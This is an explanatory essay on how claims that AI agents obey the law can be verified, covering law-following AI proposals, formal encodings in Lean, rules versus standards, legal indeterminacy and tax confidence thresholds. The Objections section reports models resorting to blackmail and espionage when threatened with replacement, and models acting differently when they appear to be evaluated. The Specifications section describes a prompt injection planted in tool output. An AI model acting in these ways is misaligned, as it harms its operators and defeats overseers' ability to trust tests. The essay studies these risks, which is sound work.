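# Verifying that an AI obeys the law, and what formal encodings of law contribute

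## What a claim of verified legal compliance says

Verified legal compliance is the claim that someone has checked an AI system against the law and found that it obeys. People make this claim mostly about AI agents, which take actions such as placing orders, moving money or sending messages, rather than about chatbots that only write text. The evidence may be a test in which the agent refused a few hundred illegal requests, a mathematical proof about its software, or a judge's ruling on something it did. Each kind of evidence supports different conclusions, and someone who hears only that the agent is "verified" cannot tell which kind was used.

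"The law" also includes several kinds of text. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. A regulation is a more detailed set of requirements that a government body issues under powers granted by a statute. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must follow, or at least consider, in similar cases. An agent can comply with the wording of a statute and still break a regulation made under it, or act on an interpretation that a court has rejected.

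*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to build legal rules into AI systems, lists the choices a designer has to make before "complies with the law" means anything definite. The designer has to choose whose law applies (that of the place where the agent runs, where its developer is based, or where the affected people live), which areas of law count, how to interpret them, and whether the assurance is a probability or a formal guarantee. Nobody can check a claim of compliance that leaves these choices open.

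### The law-following AI proposal

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles should refuse to break the law even when their principal, the person or body they work for, orders them to. The paper defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which is more than the products on sale at the time could do. It assumes that such an agent will be loyal to its principal. When that loyalty conflicts with the law, a law-following agent refuses to break the law, while what the paper calls an "AI henchman", like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, obeys the law only where breaking it would harm the principal more than help.

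An AI henchman would not fear prison or turn informer as a human accomplice might, and its owner may be able to erase its memory. In one of the article's two scenarios, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and the agents hack the rival's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Soldiers who received that order would have a duty to refuse it. Immunity doctrines protect governments and their officials from many claims, so suing afterwards is a weak remedy. The article therefore calls for checking agents before anyone puts them to work.

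The law places duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one, so strictly speaking it has no law to break. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares demanding that AIs follow the law, as things stand, to demanding that cows follow it. The paper proposes making agents "legal actors", which bear duties without necessarily holding rights. Until a legislature does that, a claim of compliance can only mean that the agent did nothing that would have been illegal for a human in its place.

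The proposal starts with the core of constitutional and criminal law, along with basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and does not cover every law. It also does not require perfect obedience, partly because the law is sometimes unsettled.

The article proposes that every AI agent be evaluated before deployment in a sensitive role, and be allowed to deploy only if it reaches a minimum score. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan sketch an American version, in which Congress would fund government AI agents on the condition that the government "prove", by a specified evaluation method, that they are law-following. "Prove" here means producing enough evidence, as in court. Both texts leave the design of the evaluation to later work.

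In older writing on the subject, programmers would translate a few legal rules into code and build them into the machine. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made that approach outdated. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and today's chatbots and agents run on such models. These models can read a statute in ordinary English and reason about it, so an agent would look up the law, apply it, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time on a benchmark called LegalBench, but that models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Models have improved quickly since then, and by 2025 a later OpenAI model had earned several A+ grades on law school exams.

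So this proposal for law-abiding AI does without a formal version of the law, and its evidence of compliance would consist of test results.

An agent that can read the law will not necessarily obey it. The article accepts that agents will not follow the law by default, because developers do not know how to make a system reliably respect whatever constraint they choose, and because an agent that reliably served its principal would also serve a criminal one. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires compliance with applicable laws. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that legal compliance is not among the "hard constraints" in the corresponding document for Anthropic's Claude.

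### Objections

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts the legal part of the proposal but doubts the technical part. She points out that some entities already have legal duties without being legal persons. For example, claimants can sue Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts, regulators can sanction them, and a supervisor must authorise them before they start.

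Her main complaint is that the article argues well for the legitimacy of law as a target but gives no technical reason to think an agent would be easier to align with law than with anything else. She argues that if developers cannot reliably instil honesty, they cannot reliably instil lawfulness. She cites experiments in which Anthropic researchers placed 16 models in simulated companies and set the models' goals against their operators' wishes, or threatened to replace them. Every major model did some harm, most notably blackmail and corporate espionage, and explicit prohibitions only partly reduced it. In another study, five of 25 models behaved measurably differently depending on whether they appeared to be under evaluation or in real use. A certificate based on pre-release tests could therefore reward what she calls "performative compliance". O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan had also asked how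 anyone can be sure that agents will be as lawful unobserved as they are when watched, but did not offer an answer.

The encouraging evidence she reports is narrower. Researchers gave eight models 322 requests for help violating the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90 percent of them. But the requests were blatant, and a real wrongdoer would disguise them. She would repeat such tests under pressure, over long exchanges and after every material update, and would keep monitoring the agent once it is in use.

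Hernandez Delgado also argues that an agent that optimises for the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one that aims at its spirit has to judge what the law is for, which in her view takes us back to teaching it values. The second claim seems overstated, because judges look for purposes too, and when they disagree the legal system has a procedure for settling the matter. O'Keefe and colleagues count this procedure among law's chief advantages over ethics. But somebody must still choose a method of interpretation before a test of compliance can have right answers.

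The closest thing to a reply, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), concedes this. It treats the choice between a textualist agent (one that goes by the words) and a purposivist one as an explicit design decision. It agrees that the policy needs some method for judging whether an agent is law-following enough, and it lists problems with legal benchmarks: test questions leak into training data, developers game the scores, and results from one jurisdiction do not carry over to another. Workshop participants also raised legal objections. Calling the agent a legal actor may draw attention away from the company that built it. A fair finding that an agent broke a duty may require giving it procedural rights, such as counsel or an appeal, which the report says "seems correct". Automatic obedience could also give rarely enforced provisions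 effects that their legislators never intended. The report leaves open how far anyone still needs symbolic representations of legal rules, now that language models can read the originals.

### Specifications and proofs

One argument for symbolic representation starts from the weakness that Hernandez Delgado identifies, which is that an agent may behave well only while someone is watching. Its builders can stop relying on its dispositions and put a gate in front of its actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate between the language model and its tools that lets an action through only if it meets a written policy. In one example, a shop's agent receives text from a tool in which an attacker has planted an instruction to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card. The gate denies the charge because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account. On the τ²-bench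 benchmark, agents made at least 33 policy-violating calls without the gate and none with it.

A gate of this kind needs its policy written in a form that leaves nothing to judgement, such as formal logic. Formal logic is a notation with a fixed grammar and fixed rules for what follows from what, so a machine can check each step of an argument by its form alone. A specification states, in such a notation, what a system must do. A proof is a sequence of permitted steps from stated assumptions to a conclusion, for instance that the system meets its specification. *LEANGUARD* uses Lean, a proof assistant in which people or machines write proofs and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step.

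*Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies proof-checking to legal reasoning, gives two reasons to trust a kernel. It is small, which leaves little room for undetected errors, and no language model can influence it, because it operates on the formal program alone. For the same reason, it cannot compare the program with the statute book. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematical research into Lean, divides the work in the same way. Lean certifies that the formal text is well formed and that no step is missing, and a separate judge handles the remaining checks.

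The 33 forbidden calls, then, are calls that a Lean policy forbids. Whether any statute forbids them is another matter.

### The chain from legal text to behaviour

To get from "the agent meets its specification" to "the agent obeys the law", five things have to be right together:

- the legal sources: someone has found every statute, regulation and precedent that applies, in its current version
- the interpretation: someone has read those sources as the law requires
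- the encoding: a version of the legal text in a programming language or formal logic, which has to match that reading
- the facts: the system describes the actual situation correctly in the terms the encoding uses
- the behaviour: the system really does what the encoding requires

Suppose a statute sets a speed limit of 50 km/h in built-up areas, and an engineer encodes it for a self-driving car as follows, where *t* is any moment of the journey:

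BuiltUp(*t*) → Speed(*t*) ≤ 50

The formula means that whenever the car is in a built-up area, its speed is at most 50. The engineer then proves that, given the readings it receives, the car's control software never commands a speed that would violate the formula. Each row below introduces one fault and keeps everything else correct.

| Link | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sources | Nobody noticed a new regulation that lowers the limit to 30 on streets with a school | The car passes the school at 48 |
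| Interpretation | The engineer takes a built-up area to begin at the first house; the courts hold that it begins at the town sign | The car does 80 between the sign and the house |
| Encoding | The engineer understands the limit but writes a formula about average speed over each minute | The car touches 65 and slows down again |
| Facts | A garage fits larger tyres, so the sensor reports 50 when the true speed is 54 | The car speeds while its log shows 50 |
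| Behaviour | A remote-driving mode bypasses the software that the proof covers | A remote operator drives at 70 |

In every row, the car breaks the law even though the engineer's proof of the formula is still valid, so rechecking the proof would find no error. A fault can also be harmless. For example, a sensor that reads too high keeps the car slow and lawful. The claim of compliance is then true by luck, and the proof is a poor reason to believe it.

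An agent that reads the law in ordinary language has no encoding to get wrong, but it still needs the other links. It also interprets the law afresh in each case, so it may misread a provision in one case and not in the next. A misreading in an encoding is the same every time and stays in one place where a reviewer can look for it, which is an advantage only if someone competent does the review.

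The same analysis applies to real claims. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that trade securities. Compliance officers write a firm's limits in English, for example that no trade may exceed 10 percent of the capital available that day. An AI model translates the limits into Lean, and Lean's kernel must approve each proposed trade. The abstract describes the system as "directly satisfying" several requirements, including Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. That rule, as Rashie quotes it, requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk and thresholds that are "appropriate". The kernel can confirm that a trade stays within the 10 percent limit, but not that the limit is appropriate for the firm. A firm that picked a reckless limit would get the same approvals. The paper acknowledges that the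 output is correct relative to the formalized statement, and names the translation into Lean as the system's primary vulnerability. The claim that the system directly satisfies the rule is much stronger than these two admissions allow.

### Tests, proofs and court rulings

Evidence of compliance comes in three strengths, and they do not form a simple ladder, because breadth and authority come apart.

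The most common way to check compliance is to test the agent on cases. The 322 requests about the laws of war are one example, and the pre-deployment evaluation that O'Keefe and colleagues want would be another. Tests can check the whole chain at once, including the parts nobody has formalised, if the situations are realistic and someone who knows the law marks the answers. But they cover only the cases tried, and even those results are weaker evidence if the agent can tell a test from real use.

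A proof that an AI meets a specification covers every case the specification describes, including cases nobody thought of, which no number of tests can do. But the proof doesn't establish that the AI obeys the law, because the specification may differ from what the law requires.

A court's ruling that some conduct was lawful has an authority that the other two lack. If a test's author and an engineer disagree about what "built-up area" means, a court can settle the question. But a ruling covers much less than the other two, because it applies to one set of past facts under the law of one jurisdiction, and a higher court may reverse it. It may guide similar cases as precedent, but it does not establish how the same agent will behave next week or after an update. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many of the legal rules that bind the executive branch of the US government are unlikely ever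 to come before a court in a form it could decide, and government is where they most want law-following agents.

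## Which provisions can be written as code: rules, standards and open texture

An engineer who wants to prove that a system obeys part of the law must first choose which provisions to encode, and provisions differ in how much the legislature has already decided. Surden (2011), in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, gives two versions of a law against dangerous driving. One forbids driving faster than 65 miles per hour, and the other forbids driving at unsafe speeds. The speed limit takes one line of code, but someone must decide which speeds are unsafe, on which roads and in what weather, before anyone can encode the ban on unsafe speeds.

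### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call the 65-mile limit a rule and the ban on unsafe speeds a standard. In his economic analysis *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says that a rule gets its content before people act, whereas a standard gets most of its content afterwards, when a court or an official applies it to what they did.

Who has to work out what a law requires depends on when that is decided. To make a rule, the legislature has to find out in advance how fast is too fast, but only once. If it passes a standard instead, every driver must estimate what a court would think, and the court must work out the answer in each dispute. Rules therefore tend to take more effort to create, and standards take more effort to follow and apply. A rule is usually worth the extra effort when millions of people repeat much the same conduct. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey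 the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

Kaplow separates this question from how complicated a law is. A rule can be very long, with a different limit for every road and vehicle, and a standard can be one sentence. For encoding, length matters much less than timing. Grimmelmann (2022) reports in *Programming Languages and Law* that the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and that the tax authority's software uses it to calculate what each taxpayer owes. A one-line duty to drive safely is harder to encode than that entire tax code. Grimmelmann thinks encoding best suits areas of law that use rules, where the people involved value clarity highly and the same structures recur, as in wills and trusts.

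A coder who replaces "unsafe" with a number makes a decision that the legislature put off. The coder has no authority to make that decision, even if the number is sensible.

### The vehicle in the park

Even with a rule, the legislature cannot foresee everything the words might have to cover. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this in 1945. He asked what we would say if an animal that had always seemed to be a cat grew to a gigantic size. People use the word "cat" without uncertainty today, but its accepted meaning does not settle whether that animal would still be one. Waismann thought that more exact definitions could remove vagueness, but that no definition could cover every such possibility.

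*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) brought a similar idea into legal theory with the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said a word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. In the penumbra, a judge cannot deduce the answer and has to consider what the rule ought to cover.

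Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, challenged Hart's account of the supposedly easy cases. He imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. Schauer, writing in the *New York University Law Review*, explains that Fuller took Hart to be claiming that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core of a rule. Fuller thought that we find cases easy only because we already know roughly what the rule is for.

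His second example is a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. A program that tests whether a person is asleep would classify the passenger as guilty and the other man as innocent, which is presumably the reverse of what the legislature intended.

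Hart answered the broader charge by arguing that general words need some standard cases that nobody doubts, or people could not use them to regulate anything. He accepted that judges look to aims and policies in the penumbra, but he warned against treating all legal questions as if they belonged there. He did not defend mechanical judging either. Notes from Pomona College on his article illustrate its risks with a judge who notices that every past case involved something with four wheels that ran on land under its own power, and adopts those features as the definition. Under that definition, helicopters may land in the park, but large battery-powered toy cars may not enter. In 1983 Hart conceded to Fuller that a rule's obvious purpose can settle a case that ordinary usage leaves open.

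Hart seems right that most cases a coder faces are clear. Almost everything that drives into a park is an ordinary vehicle, and an encoding of the rule will classify it correctly. Fuller's examples still matter for a proof, because a proof also covers cases nobody foresaw, and the specification will be wrong in some of them. A coder can add exceptions for memorials and ambulances, but only after someone has thought of them.

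### Other reasons a text may not settle a case

Open texture is one of several defects that people tend to lump together as "ambiguity". They need different remedies.

| Problem | Example | What the coder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: the text has two or more distinct meanings | A list that begins with "such as" might be complete or only illustrative | A choice between the meanings |
| Vagueness: the meaning has no sharp edge | Passing a school at 90 mph is unsafe and at 5 mph it is not, but no exact speed divides the two | A dividing line, which the text does not contain |
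| Gap: no provision covers the case | A statute gives an office 30 days to answer an application and has no provision for an office that never answers | A new provision |
| Conflict: two provisions require incompatible things | One law requires a bank to keep customer records for five years, and another requires it to delete them on request | An order of priority |
| Open texture: a clear term meets an unforeseen case | A delivery robot rolls into Hart's park | A way to notice the case and refer it to a person |

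Legislatures can remove some of these problems. Surden points to the US Copyright Act, which uses "such as" to introduce a list of purposes that may count as fair use, and states in a separate provision that those words are illustrative. He calls that provision a disambiguating meta-rule, meaning a rule that settles in advance how to read other rules. A coder can follow such a rule directly when encoding the provisions it covers.

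Vagueness is more troublesome than ambiguity. *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (Grimmelmann, 2023) uses legal theorists' distinction between interpretation, which finds out what a text means, and construction, which decides its legal effect. Interpretation can resolve an ambiguity by selecting the best of the possible meanings. When a text is vague, its meaning does not settle its legal effect, so lawyers have to decide that effect on other grounds, such as the drafters' goals, historical practice or the likely consequences. A program that runs correctly has one definite effect, so the coder has to make these decisions before the program can run. A reader who sees only the finished code cannot tell which lines came from the statute and which the coder supplied.

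### Surden's variable determinacy thesis

Millions of Americans still use software to work out their income tax. Surden explains this by arguing that legal outcomes are much more predictable in some areas of law than in others, and that computers can apply the law where outcomes are fairly predictable. He calls this the variable determinacy thesis. Predictability depends on how much choice officials have about which laws to apply, which facts to count, and how to apply the laws to the facts.

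Applying personal income tax law involves few sources of uncertainty. Most taxpayers need to look at only one title of the federal code. Employers and banks report most of the amounts that matter, and terms such as "spouse" have a broad settled core. The word "reasonable" occurs 378 times in that title, but mostly in provisions about penalties and defences and seldom in those that set the tax. Constitutional law involves much more uncertainty. Surden cites a study in which legal experts correctly predicted the outcomes of only 59 percent of Supreme Court cases.

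Surden was writing about programs that follow explicit rules. A language model today will give an opinion on whether a school's reason for restricting speech is "legitimate", which Surden thought no purely deductive program could do. But that opinion covers only one case, so the engineer still has no formula to use in a proof.

One objection to the thesis is that provisions that look like rules have open terms hidden in them or next to them. New York's speed limits are numbers, but the same section of its traffic law requires drivers to drive at a speed that is reasonable and prudent for the conditions, so a driver in thick fog can break the law while well below the limit. A red-light camera may ticket an ambulance on its way to an emergency. Surden discusses a building code that requires every bedroom to have at least one window 20 inches wide. Measuring the width is easy, but someone must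 first decide whether a glass door or a wall of glass bricks is a window.

Surden accepts that such cases exist but replies that they are rare, since nearly all windows are plainly windows. This is a good defence of software that only has to be right most of the time, such as a program that helps architects check their drawings. It is a weaker defence of a claim to have proved compliance, because a proof must cover the rare cases too.

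Another weakness of the tax example as evidence is that some of the predictability comes from the restraint of officials rather than the text of the law. Surden reports that the authorities audit only a little over 1 percent of returns and tend to accept a layperson's reading of the law if it is plausible and honest. In his account, a taxpayer's figure only needs to be acceptably close to the official one. If the software misreads a provision in a plausible way, the error may go unchallenged for years. Surden remarks that tax software companies have become the de facto arbiters of what much of US law means.

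Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, argues against the view that human judges are no longer necessary because law is certain and determinate. Surden never claims this, and Lucy's argument does not refute his much more modest thesis. But that thesis does seem to sort the law too coarsely. A single sentence of a building code can contain both a measurement that anyone can encode and a noun that someone has to interpret, so a coder has to go through a provision term by term.

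### Three ways to encode "reasonable excuse"

Schedule 55 to the United Kingdom's Finance Act 2009 imposes a £100 penalty for a late tax return, unless the taxpayer had a reasonable excuse. As a formula, where *p* is a taxpayer, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

Late(*p*) ∧ ¬ReasonableExcuse(*p*) → Penalty(*p*) = 100

Checking lateness means comparing two dates. The coder has three options for handling the excuse, and the same options arise with "undue hardship" in American bankruptcy law.

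**ReasonableExcuse can be left as an input term.** The code does not define it, and a person answers yes or no in each case. Surden calls such a recorded answer a "captured legal assertion". In his example, an architect labels a shape in an electronic drawing as a window, and the software then checks its width. This option stays closest to the statute, and nobody has to rewrite the code when a court changes its view of what is reasonable.

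But it gives up most of the assurance. An engineer who proves that the system never fines a taxpayer with a reasonable excuse has proved only that it never fines a taxpayer for whom somebody has ticked the box. Ticking the box is a legal decision, although the system stores the answer like any other fact, and the person making it may have a stake in the result. Surden suggests, for example, that a company could treat each purchase on an employee's business card as an assertion that the purchase was for business. An employee who used the card for a family dinner would then be making a false assertion. A partial remedy is to compute the outcome for each possible answer. Grimmelmann describes a language called s(LAW) that does this for ambiguous and discretionary terms, so a reviewer can at least see whether the disputed term affects the result.

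**The coder might replace "reasonable excuse" with a threshold**, such as a hospital stay of at least seven days in the month before the deadline. The system then needs only hospital records and treats like cases alike, and an engineer can prove properties of it that don't depend on anyone's opinion. But it also fines a woman whose husband died the day before the deadline, and excuses a man who had booked his operation months earlier and could easily have filed first.

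A better threshold would reduce these errors, but the coder would still have turned a standard into a rule. Legislatures often choose an open term so that someone can consider the circumstances later. Diver argues in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that legal rules work only when people interpret them in context, and that the openness of natural language is part of what makes them law. This argument describes "reasonable excuse" well but is hard to accept for a table of tax rates.

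Thresholds work better when an agent is limiting its own conduct and can be cautious. A self-driving car that must avoid "unsafe" speeds can keep to a speed that almost any court would accept, though this will make some journeys slower. A tax office has no cautious option, because it misapplies the Schedule whether it fines someone with a good excuse or lets off someone without one.

**A programmer can list factors and give them weights.** Suppose that serious illness scores 3 points, a death in the family 3, telling the tax office promptly 2, and each previous late return minus 1, and that a total of 4 or more counts as a reasonable excuse. A taxpayer who was seriously ill and promptly telephoned the office scores 5 and pays no penalty. This looks more like what a judge does, since several circumstances count and none is decisive.

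A taxpayer who was in a coma could not telephone, so she scores 3 and pays the fine. Failing to call should count against a taxpayer only if she could have called, but the scheme adds up points as if the factors were independent. A coder can patch this case, but others like it will arise, and any circumstance missing from the list, such as a failure of the filing website, scores nothing. The weights do not come from the statute either. The coder could derive them statistically from past decisions, and such methods can predict well. In the Supreme Court study that Surden cites, a statistical model was right 75 percent of the time, more often than the experts. But a model that is wrong in a quarter of cases is a poor definition of what the law requires.

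### How far precedent narrows a standard

Courts can make a standard less open as they apply it. Once a higher court has held that a certain kind of excuse is or is not reasonable, the next taxpayer can know the answer before acting, which by Kaplow's definition makes that part of the standard a rule. The coder, who has no authority to settle the question, can then encode the court's answer. Where courts have decided many cases on similar facts, a large part of a standard may become fit for encoding, leaving a person to decide only the rest.

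Legislatures also narrow standards. Under Schedule 55, lack of money is no excuse unless it results from events outside the taxpayer's control. This helps a coder considerably, though someone must still judge what was outside the taxpayer's control. The schedule also requires a taxpayer whose excuse has ended to file "without unreasonable delay", which clarifies the original standard but adds a new one.

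Courts can also loosen a standard they have narrowed. In 1927, in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman*, the US Supreme Court turned the duty to take care at a railway crossing into something close to a rule. A driver who could not otherwise be sure that no train was near had to stop and get out to look. In 1934, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the Court limited that ruling, observing that getting out is often useless and sometimes dangerous, since a train may arrive while the driver is walking back to the car. An encoding of the 1927 rule would then have needed rewriting, although no legislature had changed the law. A coder who relies on precedent should therefore record which decision each line rests on, and someone must keep reading new decisions for as long as the program is in use.

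## What counts as compliance when the law is unsettled

Anyone verifying that an AI system obeys the law has to judge whether its decisions are lawful, including those that depend on a vague or disputed provision. Judging those decisions requires a compliance standard, the test an action must pass to count as lawful when people can read the law in more than one way. The choice of standard matters more if much of the law is unsettled, and legal theorists disagree widely about how much is.

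### How far the law is indeterminate

The most sceptical view came from critical legal studies, a movement that spread through American law schools in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of its members argued that legal doctrine allows a judge to justify any result in any case, and that politics therefore decides the outcome. Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, describes one of their methods for showing this, which was to match each rule with a counter-rule. In contract law, for example, a promise to pay a builder extra for work he already owes is not binding, because the customer gets nothing new in return. But a judge who wants to enforce the promise can find that the two sides cancelled the old contract and made a new one at the higher price.

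Solum uses easy cases to show that not every case is open. A homeowner who eats ice cream in her own house breaks no law, and the first paragraph of Solum's article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal. A judge could rule otherwise, but no lawyer would accept the ruling as a correct application of the law. Solum then compares the set of all orders a judge could imaginably issue with the set of results a judge could reconcile with the legal materials.

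- The law is determinate in a case if exactly one result squares with the materials.
- It is indeterminate if every imaginable result does.
- It is underdeterminate if the materials exclude some results but still leave a choice.

The US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35. Girardeau Spann, a critical scholar, argued that the principle underlying this rule might be maturity, so a court could allow a precocious 34-year-old to serve. Solum replied that a court applying this principle would still have to reject an immature eleven-year-old, so Spann has shown at most that the law is underdeterminate.

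An engineer usually asks only whether an act is lawful. Solum's distinction doesn't help when the law leaves that question unsettled, because there are only two possible answers and both remain open. The distinction is more useful across the whole range of an agent's conduct. If easy cases are as common as Solum thinks, an engineer can check most of what an agent does without choosing a compliance standard.

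Pi's *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* defends a radical scepticism about law. It offers two theorems meant to show that neither precedents nor statutes can limit the set of legally correct outcomes, and concludes that any regularity in judges' decisions must come from outside the law, for instance from economic or social pressures. Solum had already answered a similar argument, which its defenders drew from Wittgenstein. His reply was that although it is logically possible that a blue Mercedes is not a "motor vehicle" on Tuesdays, that defence would not succeed for anyone who drove one through a red light on a Tuesday. This seems good enough for practical purposes. If Pi is right, a verifier could still predict what courts do, but matching those predictions would not show that an AI complies with the law.

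The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and *Law's Empire* (1986) that even a hard case almost always has one right answer, which follows from the principles that best fit and morally justify the existing statutes and decisions. In one of his examples, a New York court in 1889 refused to let a grandson inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the statute on wills contained no exception for murderers. The court relied on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong, and Dworkin counted that principle as part of the law.

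Solum points out that several competing theories may justify the same body of rules, which is a difficulty for Dworkin's method because it makes the meaning of a rule depend on its justification. Endicott (1997) argues in his doctoral thesis that vague language leaves some, but not all, legal requirements indeterminate. He disagrees with theorists who think judges have the means to decide every case according to law.

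Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and learning, who could find the right answer to an unsettled legal question. Lawyers who disagree have no agreed way to learn which of them Hercules would side with. So even if Dworkin is right that such an answer exists, a verifier cannot check an agent's decisions against it and needs another standard.

### Candidate standards

One possible standard for compliance is what the highest court would hold if the case reached it. This is a sensible way to judge past decisions when such a ruling exists, but a poor instruction to an agent, which has to act before the ruling and may face questions that never reach any court. The court's answer can also change, as the Supreme Court's did on railway crossings between 1927 and 1934.

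An agent can at least estimate what a court would do. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting something. O'Keefe and colleagues find a predictive standard more appealing than leaving the agent to its own considered judgment, because its own reasoning might lead it to act on radically unorthodox conclusions. Predicting court decisions ties the agent to an institution with authority to settle disputes. They add that people may reasonably use prediction to decide how to act even if Holmes was wrong about what law is.

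A pure prediction test would count too much as compliance, however. An agent could correctly predict acquittal because it plans to bribe the judge, hide the evidence or persuade the president to issue a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues would exclude such considerations, and they cite the "Erie guess" as a model. A US federal court makes an Erie guess about how a state's highest court would rule when it has to apply state law and the state's own decisions are inconclusive. It would be improper for the federal court to base that guess on a particular state judge's habit of taking bribes. A permissible prediction is therefore about how judges would respond to legal arguments, which requires some of the interpretation that prediction was supposed to avoid. Such predictions are also hard to make well, even for the legal experts in the Supreme Court study that Surden cites.

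Under a more lenient standard, an agent complies if it follows a reasonable reading of the law in good faith. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partially defines "reasonable". An interpretation must rely on the text of the rules, have legal or practical support for its method, and contain no contradictions. The paper then measures ambiguity by how much reasonable interpreters disagree, using entropy, which is zero when they all agree. If 60 out of 100 interpreters would allow an act and 40 would forbid it, the entropy is about 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question. A designer can reduce the disagreement by limiting the permitted methods of interpretation, much as legal canons restrict judges.

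These criteria do not test good faith. O'Keefe and colleagues want to distinguish an agent that tries to follow the law from one that merely produces a defence for what it was going to do anyway, but a capable language model can write a coherent, well-supported argument for either side of many disputes. A verifier could check whether the agent reads a provision the same way when that reading would work against its principal's aims, though models' legal answers also vary for reasons other than bad faith.

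Compliance could also be defined by a confidence threshold, which permits an act if it is likely enough to be lawful, or by an all-readings test, which permits an act only if it is lawful on every plausible reading of the law. The all-readings test protects people from the agent's mistakes about interpretation, but someone has to decide which readings are plausible.

### Graded confidence in US tax practice

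American tax lawyers have used confidence thresholds for decades. Under *Substantial understatement of income tax*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a taxpayer who substantially understates the tax due pays a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall. The penalty does not apply to a disputed item if the taxpayer had "substantial authority" for it, meaning that the weight of the statutes, rulings, cases and other recognised authorities in its favour is substantial compared with the weight against. The taxpayer's own belief is irrelevant. The chance of escaping an audit is also excluded, and O'Keefe and colleagues want similar exclusions for an agent's predictions.

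In one of the regulation's examples, a taxpayer reports $2,734 in tax but owes $12,339, a difference of $9,605. Because substantial authority supported one of the disputed items, the understatement for penalty purposes falls to $8,163. That reduces the penalty by about $288, but the taxpayer still owes the whole $12,339. Tax law thus separates being right about the law from having a position good enough to avoid a penalty. *Tax Penalties and Tax Compliance* (Doran, 2009) argues that the penalty rules not only deter people but also define what a taxpayer must do to count as compliant.

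The "reasonable basis" standard is lower than substantial authority, and "more likely than not" is higher. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes reasonable basis as significantly higher than "not frivolous" and more than a "merely arguable" position. These standards also apply to the professionals who prepare returns. According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, a preparer generally needs substantial authority to avoid a penalty, but a reasonable basis is enough if the return discloses the position. A tax shelter position must meet the "more likely than not" standard.

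Only "more likely than not" has an official number, a likelihood above 50 percent. Practitioners assign numbers to the other standards by convention, and they disagree. The Federal Bar Association's slides *Reliance on Authorities Penalties and Penalty Defenses* (2022) put reasonable basis at 20 percent or more. The law firm Wood LLP's *How Tax Opinions Help* gives roughly one in three, but another of the firm's articles, *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before*, gives 20 or 25 percent.

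| Level | Official number | Conventional figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | None | 20 percent (Federal Bar Association); 20 to 25 percent or one in three (Wood LLP) |
| Substantial authority | None | About 40 percent (Wood LLP) |
| More likely than not | Over 50 percent | Over 50 percent |
| "Should", a stronger opinion that lawyers give | None | About 60 percent (Wood LLP) |

A $33 billion merger once depended on these distinctions. One company could withdraw because its law firm would not give a "should" opinion, and a Delaware court found the refusal reasonable (Raskolnikov 2017, *Probabilistic Compliance*). The probabilities attached to these opinions are less precise than they look. In *Probably?*, Lawsky explains that such a probability can mean either the share of similar cases that turn out a certain way (the frequentist meaning) or a person's degree of belief (the subjectivist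 meaning). A new legal question may have no similar cases to count, so the number is often just a lawyer's belief.

Errors also build up when one legal conclusion depends on another. The blog Federal Tax Procedure (2019) describes an opinion whose second step depends on its first. If each step is 51 percent likely to be right, the whole opinion is only about 26 percent likely to be right (0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26). An AI agent that applies ten provisions in a row, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being read correctly, gets all ten right only about 60 percent of the time. A threshold therefore has to apply to the final conclusion.

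Raskolnikov thinks compliance with uncertain law is unavoidably a matter of probability, and observes that enforcers want a higher probability but do not demand certainty. He also describes how such a system decays when clients press their lawyers to approve cheaper and riskier positions. Unless the government intervenes, the lawyers come to read a vague standard as more and more forgiving. Developers who estimate the legality of their own agents' acts would face the same temptation to read the law leniently.

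A 40 percent standard is also less risky in tax than in some other areas, because a taxpayer who turns out to be wrong can pay what was due. An agent that unlawfully publishes someone's medical records cannot undo the act, which is a reason to require more confidence that its action is lawful.

### One act under three readings

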